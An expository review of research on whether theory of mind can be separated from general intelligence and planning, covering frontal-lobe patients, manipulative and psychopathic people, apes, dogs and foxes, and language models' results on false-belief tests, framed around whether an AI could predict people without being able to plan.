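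These cases show that an adult can reason about beliefs without working grammar, but not that someone could learn to do so without it, since SA had used language normally for decades before his illness. The older Nicaraguan signers, who grew up without a full language, generally failed. Perhaps language helps people develop the ability but isn't needed to use it. That would also explain why English scores predict social scores in students even though SA could manage with hardly any English.

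SA could reason about beliefs without grammar, but his non-verbal reasoning was good, so his case doesn't show that belief reasoning is possible without general intelligence. Similarly, a trained AI system that can still predict people after losing some other ability may have needed that ability to learn to predict them.

### Frontal damage, intelligence and planning

People with damage to the frontal lobes often do badly on social tests, but they also tend to lose some *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. To test whether this loss explains the social difficulties, María Roca, John Duncan and others adjusted patients' scores for fluid intelligence and checked whether any gap between patients and healthy people remained.

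*Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2013) summarises the group's first study of patients with frontal lobe damage. Some patients struggled to sort cards by a rule that kept changing or to list words beginning with a given letter. Lower fluid intelligence fully explained these problems, but not the patients' problems with social tests. Roca and colleagues extended the distinction to a form of dementia that gradually damages the frontal lobes, and the group has reported a broadly similar pattern in several other disorders.

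*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* used the *faux pas test* as its social measure. In the test's stories, a character says something awkward without realising it, such as complaining about an ugly vase to the friend who bought it. To notice the mistake, a reader has to keep track of what the speaker doesn't know and how the listener will feel. After the adjustment, patients still did worse than healthy people on this test, but their deficits on the conventional tests were no longer statistically significant.

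There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, adjusting for an imperfect measure of fluid intelligence removes only part of the effect of intelligence, so some of the remaining gap may still be due to it. Second, deficits on non-social tests can also remain after the adjustment. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found that frontal patients were 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on fluid intelligence but 1.30 below on listing words. The word-listing deficit remained after adjustment, contrary to what Roca's group had found.

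In Roca's studies, deficits on tests of multitasking also remained after adjusting for intelligence. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes these as tests of the ability to choose and keep hold of higher-level goals while dealing with smaller ones, which is close to strategic capability. So frontal damage can impair social understanding more than lower intelligence would predict, but it often impairs the pursuit of complex goals as well. This combination is discouraging if the aim is a system that predicts people but can't plan.

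A patient known as GT is a better precedent. In 2004 Bird and colleagues reported that a stroke had destroyed much of the middle of her frontal lobes on both sides. She had trouble with planning and memory, and sometimes recounted events that had never happened, but she showed no significant impairment on tests of theory of mind. This was surprising, because the damage included areas that are reliably active when healthy people do such tests. GT's case is a single dissociation, so the planning tests may just have been harder than the theory of mind tests. Even so, it shows that a person can lose much of their ability to plan and still pass tests of understanding what other people think.

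Another patient, EVR, could answer questions about social life very well but couldn't use the answers. He was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour and some of the surrounding frontal lobe. His intelligence was still above average afterwards, but he lost his savings in a venture with a disreputable partner, and his marriage broke down. Saver and Damasio (1991) asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict how people would respond and describe the steps towards a social goal. He did as well as healthy people or better. Antonio Damasio later recalled that, after listing plenty of options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

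EVR could plan on paper, so he isn't an example of someone who can model people without having strategic knowledge. He had the knowledge but couldn't turn it into sensible choices. An AI developer can't count on a similar deficit to limit a system, because if the system produces good plans on request, someone could connect it to another program that carries them out.

### Manipulative and callous people

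Understanding what others think could make someone kinder or better at conning people. Psychologists have studied this by testing people high in *Machiavellianism*, a tendency to deceive and manipulate others, and people with *psychopathy*, which combines callousness with impulsive or antisocial behaviour.

Blain, Kent and colleagues (2025), in *Constructs across a hierarchical, dimensional model of psychopathology show differential associations*, studied 337 people from the general public and 316 others, most of whom had a history of psychosis or a close relative with one. Participants completed personality questionnaires and took tests of social understanding and general ability. Those who described themselves as more manipulative and deceitful did slightly better on the social tests, with associations of 0.17 in the first sample and 0.20 in the second.

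They also had higher general ability. After Blain and colleagues accounted for this, the associations were 0.10 and −0.09, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Manipulative people therefore seem to understand others no better than their general ability would predict. Their understanding also does not seem to make them behave better. Participants rated their own manipulativeness, which may differ from how often they succeed at manipulating others, and a skilled manipulator might not answer a questionnaire candidly.

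Callousness had no clear relationship with social understanding either. In the general-public sample, people who were more callous and aggressive did a little worse on the social test, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Blain and colleagues had expected a deficit because earlier research had linked psychopathy to poorer social understanding. But studies of prisoners have often found no deficit. In the 1990s, James Blair and colleagues found that psychopathic and other prisoners did about equally well on a story test of theory of mind. A later study by Blair's team found no difference on the Eyes test.

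Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) found a subtler difference among male prisoners. Each man saw a picture of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one way, and had to say how many dots he himself could see. Most people are slower at this when the figure can see a different number, because they take in its perspective without meaning to. The more psychopathic prisoners slowed down less. When the task was to report what the figure could see, they did about as well as the others. They could take another perspective when they needed to, but were less likely to do it automatically. A test in which people only report what someone else sees or thinks would miss this difference.

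## Apes, dogs and toddlers

People differ from one another much less than species do, so if social understanding can vary independently of other abilities, an animal may show this more clearly than an unusual human.

The best-known comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each spent three to five hours in total on 16 tasks. The physical tasks included tracking a reward while its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, using another person's hints to find a reward, following a gaze, or working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

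| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues favour the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, the idea that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and then use those skills to acquire most of their other abilities. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

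The averages make the contrast look clearer than it is. About two thirds of the children's social lead over chimpanzees comes from social learning, which had only three trials. Without it, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20. The tie on causality depends on one task, pulling in a reward with a stick, which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children managed in their single attempt. On the other three causality tasks, the children led by about 80% to 63%. Guessing also earned points on most of the physical tasks but few of the social ones, which would make physical differences look smaller. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may be special in their ability to reason about hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, in which case the social lead would come from something broader than social skill.

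Results from other primates raise doubts about the social tasks themselves. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. *The lemur baseline* found that lemurs, whose brains are far smaller, did better than apes on the theory of mind tasks. Those tasks involve only gaze and intentions, not beliefs. An animal that readily looks where others look could do well on part of them without understanding much.

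### Differences between individuals

The 2007 species averages can't show whether a chimpanzee that is good at physical problems also tends to be good at social ones. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities*, published by Herrmann's group in 2010, looked for factors in the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds on 15 tasks. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, while the children had two, one physical and one social. So toddlers who were good at one social task tended to be good at others, partly independently of how they did on physical problems. This is some evidence that social ability is separable from skill at physical problems across individual toddlers.

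A later study of apes doesn't fully fit this account. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) tested 48 apes from four species repeatedly over a year and a half. Scores on the non-social tasks were substantially correlated. Scores on the social tasks were not correlated with the non-social scores or with each other, so they don't clearly point to a separate social ability. Adult humans' scores on different social tests also correlate poorly with each other. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Bohn cautioned that the sample was small and that psychologists have no tests built specifically for apes.

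Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives with similar brains, but they may have opposite strengths. Bonobos did better on theory of mind tasks, especially following a gaze, and chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes. However, *Social Attention in the Two Species of Pan* raises the possibility that the species differ in what they attend to and care about rather than in ability. Some bonobos in laboratories have used tools as well as chimpanzees or better.

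### Dogs, wolves and foxes

Dogs are the usual example of an animal with more social skill than its general ability would suggest. In the *object choice task*, an experimenter hides food in one of several places and points to the right one. Dogs are good at finding the food this way, and can also use a person's gaze or a marker at the right place. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports the same skill in breeds from retrievers to toy poodles, and in Australian dingoes, which went feral long ago.

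Chimpanzees have often done worse than dogs on such tasks, though they are better at physical problems. In 2006, Juliane Bräuer and colleagues compared dogs and apes directly by giving both groups various clues to hidden food. The result was a double dissociation between species, in which the dogs made better use of communicative clues such as pointing and the apes made better use of physical ones.

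The size of the dogs' advantage is uncertain. *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* reports that chimpanzees failed when a person pointed at one of two objects to ask for it. But when Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013) tested other chimpanzees on a similar request in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, the chimpanzees did about as well as pet dogs, with large differences between individuals. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that small changes in method and the way researchers choose their animals explain much of the disagreement. Unlike most captive apes, pet dogs live with people who often point at things.

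This suggests a simpler explanation, that dogs learn what pointing means because following it gets them food. Monique Udell and colleagues supported this view in 2008 with evidence that hand-reared wolves followed pointing well, while shelter dogs did badly. If they are right, dogs follow pointing because they have had a lot of practice, not because they have a special aptitude for understanding people.

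Puppies are a good test because they have had little time to practise. Emily Bray and colleagues tested 375 retriever puppies at about eight weeks old, before they went to live in human homes. The puppies followed pointing more often than chance would predict and didn't improve over the session, which suggests they weren't learning the cue during the test. About 40% of the variation between puppies was genetic. Hannah Salomons and colleagues then compared dog puppies with wolf puppies, and gave the wolves much more human contact from soon after birth. Of the 31 dog puppies, 17 reliably chose the bowl a person indicated, while none of the 26 wolf puppies did. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control. So experience can't fully explain the skill, although Udell's wolves suggest that enough experience can make up for much of the difference between the species.

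Domestication may have changed temperament more than understanding. From 1959, geneticists in Siberia bred foxes for a single trait, friendliness towards people. In 2005, Brian Hare and colleagues reported that kits from this line followed human gestures as well as dog puppies did, and better than kits from a line not bred for tameness, although no one had selected the foxes for this skill. Perhaps ordinary foxes have most of the ability but are too frightened of people, or too uninterested in them, to use it. Salomons and colleagues' wolves had plenty of human contact but were still much warier of strangers than the dogs were. *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation* describes a similar proposal, that domestication made dogs more tolerant of others and more attentive to them.

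Dogs' social skill also doesn't extend to every kind of partner. In *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs*, Range and Virányi (2014) let six-month-old wolves and dogs watch a member of their own species open a box. The wolves readily opened it afterwards and the dogs did not. If dogs were generally better than wolves at understanding others, they should have learned at least as much from the demonstration.

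Evan MacLean and colleagues (2017) compared patterns of individual differences in 552 dogs with those in the toddlers and chimpanzees from Herrmann's studies. In dogs and toddlers, individuals who were good at one task involving cooperative communication tended to be good at the others, and these skills varied separately from skills at non-social problems. In chimpanzees, the cooperative communication skills did not cluster together in this way. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* describes this as dogs and humans evolving similar social skills independently.

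Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that dogs can use human signals unusually well without being unusually clever in other ways. They are better evidence for a simple, narrow model of humans than anything from Williams syndrome. But such a model covers very little. To follow a pointing finger, a dog has to expect food where the finger points, but it doesn't have to know anything about what the person believes or would approve of.

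### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Apes are a harder case, because they may track what people believe. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues showed apes short films and recorded where they looked. In one film, a person sees a character in a gorilla costume hide a stone in one of two boxes. While the person is away, the character moves the stone to the other box and then removes it. The person comes back and reaches out midway between the boxes. Because the stone is gone, an ape has no reason of its own to look at either box, but an ape that has followed what the person believes should look at the box where the person saw it hidden. Seventeen of 30 apes looked first at that box, five looked first at the other and eight looked at neither.

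The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might only have associated the person's bright green shirt with the scene in which they last saw it, so that when the shirt came back into view, it drew their eyes to the same box. To test this, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, replaced the person with a green semicircle and the costumed character with a grey triangle. Only 22 of 43 apes now looked at either box, and 14 of those looked first at the one Heyes's explanation predicts. Krupenye and colleagues point out that 14 out of 22 could easily be chance, but so could the difference between that result and the original 17 out of 22. The control weakens Heyes's explanation without ruling it out.

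Another objection is that apes may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, a rule about behaviour that requires no concept of belief. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, therefore used a barrier that apes could not identify as opaque or see-through from a distance. Some apes learned at close range that it was opaque, and others learned that an identical-looking one was see-through. Both groups then watched the same film, in which a person hides behind the barrier while the object moves. If apes use their own experience to work out what the person can see, only the first group should expect the person to look in the wrong place.

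The researchers scored how long each ape looked at the two boxes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{time on expected box} - \text{time on other box}}{\text{time on both boxes}}$$

Zero means no preference. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque scored well above zero, and the others scored near zero. But the apes' *first* looks did not differ between the groups, and 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box. A sceptic can also extend the rule to say that people search where they last had a clear line of sight, and that this kind of barrier does or doesn't block it. Kano and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and also mention a middle position, in which apes track where a person last encountered an object but cannot represent more complicated beliefs, such as a mistake about what the object is.

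The looking test has a poor record with humans. Krupenye and colleagues adapted it from a study of two-year-olds. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, could not reproduce that study with 160 toddlers, even though two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place even when they didn't have to consider a false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, used another looking test with 703 adults and 521 toddlers. Adults' eye movements differed depending on whether a person knew where something was, but toddlers' did not differ in the predicted way. A null result in toddlers doesn't cancel a positive one in apes, especially since Kano and colleagues' opaque group repeated the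 earlier finding, but anyone relying on the ape result should want to see it with another method. Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, provide one such result, from apes that could help a person instead of just watching.

*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports an experiment in which three bonobos watched someone hide food under one of three cups. The bonobo would get the food if a human partner found it. The partner either watched the hiding through a window in a barrier or had his view blocked. He then waited ten seconds before choosing a cup, whatever the bonobo did. The odds that a bonobo would point were more than three times as high when the partner hadn't seen the hiding, and the bonobos also pointed sooner.

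Three animals is a very small sample. The primatologist Catherine Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect. One of the three was Kanzi, who learned to communicate with symbols. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain considers him a poor guide to what an ordinary bonobo can do.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, object that a bonobo might point because it has no expectation about what its partner will do, which is different from expecting him to be ignorant. They compare this to a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner will bang on the window and point without having any idea what the stranger knows. To distinguish between these two explanations, Royka and Santos propose testing whether apes expect an ignorant person to look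 for information, or are surprised when that person finds food on the first try among 50 hiding places.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests an even simpler explanation. During practice, the bonobos learned that they would get food without pointing if their partner had watched it being hidden. If he hadn't, not pointing would get them the food only about a third of the time. In Tauzin's earlier experiment, apes had no such practice and did not adjust their pointing to what their partner knew, although human infants did on a similar test. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone can't exclude the no-expectation account, but think the ignorance account fits better with other evidence that apes track beliefs.

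A reliable rule about behaviour counts as a model of people if the purpose is to predict them. Whether an animal uses such a rule or understands beliefs still matters, because a rule learned from familiar situations may fail in new ones. Someone who understands that Sally has a false belief can predict where she will look, and also what she will say, what will surprise her and whom she will blame. Nobody has shown that apes can make that range of predictions.

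### Did social competition make primates intelligent?

Chimpanzees seem to do better on some of these tests when they are competing. Kano and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees used their own experience of a screen to decide which food they could steal unseen. When begging in other experiments, they showed no preference for a person who could see them through a visor over one who could not. According to the *social intelligence hypothesis*, general intelligence grew out of competition between animals that were modelling each other. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mostly for dealing with one another. Unlike fruit, a rival changes its behaviour to outwit other animals, so each improvement in predicting others puts pressure on them to become less predictable. The primatologist Frans de Waal gave a similar account of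 theory of mind in response to the 2016 false-belief study, according to the Science News article *Chimps, other apes take mind reading to humanlike level*.

The main evidence is that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its more complex processing. But in 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues analyzed more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did, possibly because finding ripe fruit also requires a good brain.

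Orangutans provide a more direct comparison. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones and have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. Forss and colleagues argue that evolving to learn from others also makes animals better at learning alone. If so, selecting for a social skill can also improve general skill.

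*Reading wild minds* (Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues, 2017) tested the opposite idea, the *cognitive scaffolding hypothesis*, that a species needs enough general ability before it can develop sophisticated theory of mind. Thirty-nine animals from seven primate species played simple games against computer opponents, with a familiar caregiver carrying out the computer's moves. The simplest opponents only tracked which options the animal tended to choose. More sophisticated ones were programmed to treat the animal as trying to predict them too. From each animal's sequence of choices, Devaine and colleagues estimated whether it was only repeating moves that had been rewarded or was adjusting to an opponent that was learning about it.

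Species with bigger brains were more likely to play in the second way, and group size mattered much less. Even the most sophisticated animals fell short of humans. The result is suggestive at best, because brain volume is a crude measure of general ability and seven related species give fewer than seven independent comparisons. It favours scaffolding over the idea that living in a large group is enough for good social prediction.

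These hypotheses differ on which ability came first, but under both, skill at predicting rivals is unlikely to come with little general ability. If social competition produced general intelligence, training a system to predict people better may also make it more capable at everything else. A developer will have to supply general intelligence first if social prediction depends on it. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, toddlers use their social skills to learn everything that later puts them ahead of chimpanzees, which is another reason to doubt that a lead in social skill will stay narrow.

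This evidence is about whether prediction and planning are separable across species, and natural selection favored having both for a reason that doesn't apply to AI developers. An animal that could foresee a rival's next move but couldn't plan a response would gain little from its foresight. The two abilities could therefore have evolved together even if they depend on largely different parts of the brain. Dogs may be a partial exception because people have done so much of their planning for them.

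## Language models and the false-belief test

Psychologists have to infer what an ape or a dog expects from where it looks or points. A language model is easier to test. It learns to continue text, so a researcher can give it an unfinished story about Sally and see where she goes in the next sentence. Resetting the model wipes its memory, so the researcher can repeat the same test a thousand times.

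Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested models on 40 stories about false beliefs. Half have the same plot as the Sally and Anne task. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and the model completes a sentence about where John will look. The other half involve a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside, and the model completes a sentence about what she believes is in the bag. A research assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote new stories, because the classic ones were probably in the models' training text.

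The first version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40% of the tasks. A version from January 2022 solved 70%, and one from November 2022 solved 90%. OpenAI hadn't set out to teach these models to reason about beliefs. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

### Small changes to the stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed one story of each type in four ways. Each change made the old answer wrong, but GPT-3.5, the best model in Kosinski's first study, kept giving it.

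| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
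| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Even the spacing of the text could affect the answer. GPT-3.5 was asked what Sam, who was delighted to find the transparent bag, loves eating. It favoured popcorn, but an accidental double space between two sentences shifted it towards chocolate.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorized the easy ones, and its score of 99% would be misleading.

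Kosinski replied that Ullman had picked only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail because it doesn't understand transparency, which has nothing to do with beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) describes a way to check this by adding the missing step to the story, for example that people can see what is inside a transparent bag, and testing whether the model then answers correctly.

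In a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski also made the test much stricter. Each false-belief story now had three close variants in which the character's belief is true. In the variants of the popcorn story, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her the real contents. A model that always answers as if the character is mistaken would fail these. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, making eight, and asked two questions about each: what is in the bag, and what does Sam believe? A model solved a task only if it got all 16 answers right.

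The January 2022 model's score fell from 70% to 5%, and the November 2022 model's fell from 90% to 20%. This largely supports Ullman's suspicion about GPT-3. But the score of GPT-4, from 2023, fell only from 95% to 75%.

Kosinski compared GPT-4's 75% to the performance of six-year-olds, but children don't usually have to get 16 answers right to earn one point. That requirement can turn a fairly small difference in accuracy into a large difference in score. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the questions, it would need to answer about 98% of them correctly to solve 75% of the tasks, and answering 90% correctly would solve only about 20%.

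### Scores in 2026

Newer models are close to perfect on the standard test. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 mini. All four answered every Sally and Anne question correctly. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, only Grok 3 mini made a mistake. The models were also nearly perfect on stories involving white lies, sarcasm and double bluffs.

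*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a more sensitive test, in which the subject estimates how likely a character is to look in each container. Adults who know where the object really is tend to give that place too high a probability, a bias called the *curse of knowledge*. GPT-5 did not show this bias and gave almost 100% probability to the place where the character believed the object was. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was erratic. Because GPT-5's answers were better than a typical adult's, they would be slightly wrong as predictions of what adults say.

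Some tests leave more room for improvement. *OmniToM* (2026) reports GPT-5 scores from about 73 to 91 out of 100 across seven categories. Most of the models in these papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models may do better.

Models still fail on some of Ullman's changes. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with the same kinds of change, in case the models had learned from Ullman's published ones. The four models handled most of the new stories well, but they almost always failed when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of a container. Only GPT-5 got partial credit for the transparent containers. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view.

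De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. Claude's explanation suggests that it matched the story to a familiar plot and gave the usual answer. The right answer is also debatable, since a person coming home might head for the chest before noticing the flower.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same computation. Hu and colleagues compare this to the mirror test, which an animal passes if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself,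 but the test could still be a good one for animals.

Hu and colleagues think researchers should focus on the second question, because nobody can test every situation in which people reason about minds. They describe several ways a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. In a story where Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. A company may also train its model on the questions it got wrong, which raises the score without improving the model's method, much as adding entries to a multiplication table doesn't teach anyone to multiply. This is a particular problem for models that a company can update without telling anyone.

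Researchers have responded with tests that balance the answers and keep the questions out of the training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, on which GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better than chance. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing controls from research on children and animals to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations.

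Models can also fail for reasons other than an inability to track beliefs. Altered stories are often more complicated, and people do worse on them too, though Hu and colleagues note that models' scores fall further. Putting a scene into words also changes which details seem important. A child watching dolls can ignore what the bag is made of, but a reader may assume that this detail matters because it is in the story.

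*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives an example of each problem. It compared two families of models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly at spotting a faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it could work out what the speaker didn't know but was reluctant to commit to a conclusion. Meta's LLaMA2 beat people on the faux pas test, but possibly only because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant, which is correct in a faux pas story. GPT-4 may therefore have understood people better than LLaMA2 did, despite its lower score on that test.

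### Fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked at how GPT-4o reaches its answers by giving it two problems with the same logic but different subject matter.

In the first, a man named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either one, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes one or both fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. Muchovej and colleagues tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents. They compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of a simple program that weighs beliefs, desires and effort as a sensible person would, and with versions of the program that ignore one or more of these.

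Jason should walk to the basket only if he thinks it contains something he likes and the box doesn't. "Box" is therefore the right answer about 85% of the time, and a model could score well by always giving it. But GPT-4o approximated human judgment well on this problem, agreeing more closely with the full program than with any of the cut-down ones, including one that always answers "box".

The second problem is set at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each may be an action film, a romance or both, and the character can't find out which. Waiting replaces walking, and every combination in the fruit problem has an exact counterpart. GPT-4o's predictions still matched the full program's more closely than any other program's, but the match was clearly weaker. The correlation between its predictions on the two problems was 0.48, whereas a system using the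 same principles for both should give a value close to 1.

Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the problems, giving GPT-4o the action and asking what the character believed or wanted. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly consistent between problems about fruit and problems about films, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.18 for inferences about desires, and 0.39 when it had to infer both together.

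Finally, they checked whether the forward and backward answers fit together within each problem. With the character's desires held fixed, they should follow Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief}) \times P(\text{belief})$$

Suppose Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket. If GPT-4o predicts that he would do this only when he thinks the box holds nothing but oranges, it should infer that belief when told that he did. Because a model might not follow Bayes' rule exactly, Muchovej and colleagues also used an easier test that accepted any inferred belief or desire from which GPT-4o itself would predict the action. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both problems. The researchers concluded that it has no single model of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour.

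One limitation is that the standard of comparison was a program, and real people may not treat 50 steps and an 85-minute wait as equivalent either. The easier consistency test avoids this problem because it only compares GPT-4o with itself.

A bigger limitation is that the study tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to have the same problem but leave the question open. GPT-4o and GPT-5 performed differently on the curse-of-knowledge test, so newer models may not share the problem.

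### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they do

In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in everyday situations. In one story, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes it to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary knows about the mould, and the second is whether she will pay for the can or report the mould. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable.

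Gu and colleagues used language models to write 3,600 such stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all found valid. They then tested 21 models. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87% | 24% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 94% | 35% | 16% |
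| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 41% | 22% |

The best models, including GPT-5, scored above 95% on the first question, but GPT-5 and most of the other large models scored at least 30 points lower on the second. Only o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored above 80% on the second question, with 84%.

Scores far below 50% can't come from guessing. The weaker models systematically predicted what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, even though most of them had correctly answered that she didn't. The four-year-olds in Leslie and Polizzi's experiment with the sick kitten made much the same mistake.

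The wording of the stories may contribute. Hu and colleagues' point about written scenes suggests that someone reading a two-sentence story about mouldy chips might expect the mould to come up again. Human answers were more consistent across the three questions, but Gu and colleagues had kept only stories on which their checkers agreed. Still, a system that predicts human behaviour has to answer the second question, and a high score on the first doesn't reliably show that it can.

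Matthew Riemer and colleagues also distinguish between predicting a partner, which they call *literal* theory of mind, and adapting to one, which they call *functional* theory of mind. Suppose someone playing rock, paper, scissors always chooses rock. A model with literal theory of mind can predict the next rock, and one with functional theory of mind also plays paper. Riemer and colleagues found that many open-source models were good at predicting their partner but struggled to adapt, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. *DialToM* (2026) builds on the distinction by separating questions about the state of mind of speakers in a conversation from questions about where the conversation will go next.

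This gap is more encouraging than the one in *SimpleToM* for someone who wants a predictor that can't plan, because it leaves the prediction intact. But it is a single dissociation, and choosing a good response may simply be harder than predicting, since it usually requires both a prediction and a decision. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to close the gap, since an assistant that can't adapt to its user is not very useful.

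### Does longer reasoning help?

Most leading models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The results of the two 2026 studies of how this affects theory of mind seem to conflict.

De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning makes models more reliable. Claude scored 71% on the altered stories with reasoning and 50% without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude first answered that Jake would believe his own label, then corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues concluded that reasoning helped the model consistently use an ability it already had. They tested only a few stories of each kind.

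They also cite benchmark results from an earlier study, one set of which is less favourable. On a reworded version of the Sally and Anne task, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63% on false beliefs and 66% on true beliefs when set to reason briefly. At the highest reasoning setting, it scored almost 100% on false beliefs but only 29% on true ones, so its average didn't change. More reasoning seems to have made it answer as if characters were mistaken, the shortcut that Kosinski's controls were designed to catch. OpenAI's larger o1 model also did much better on false beliefs than on true ones, but its average rose with more reasoning.

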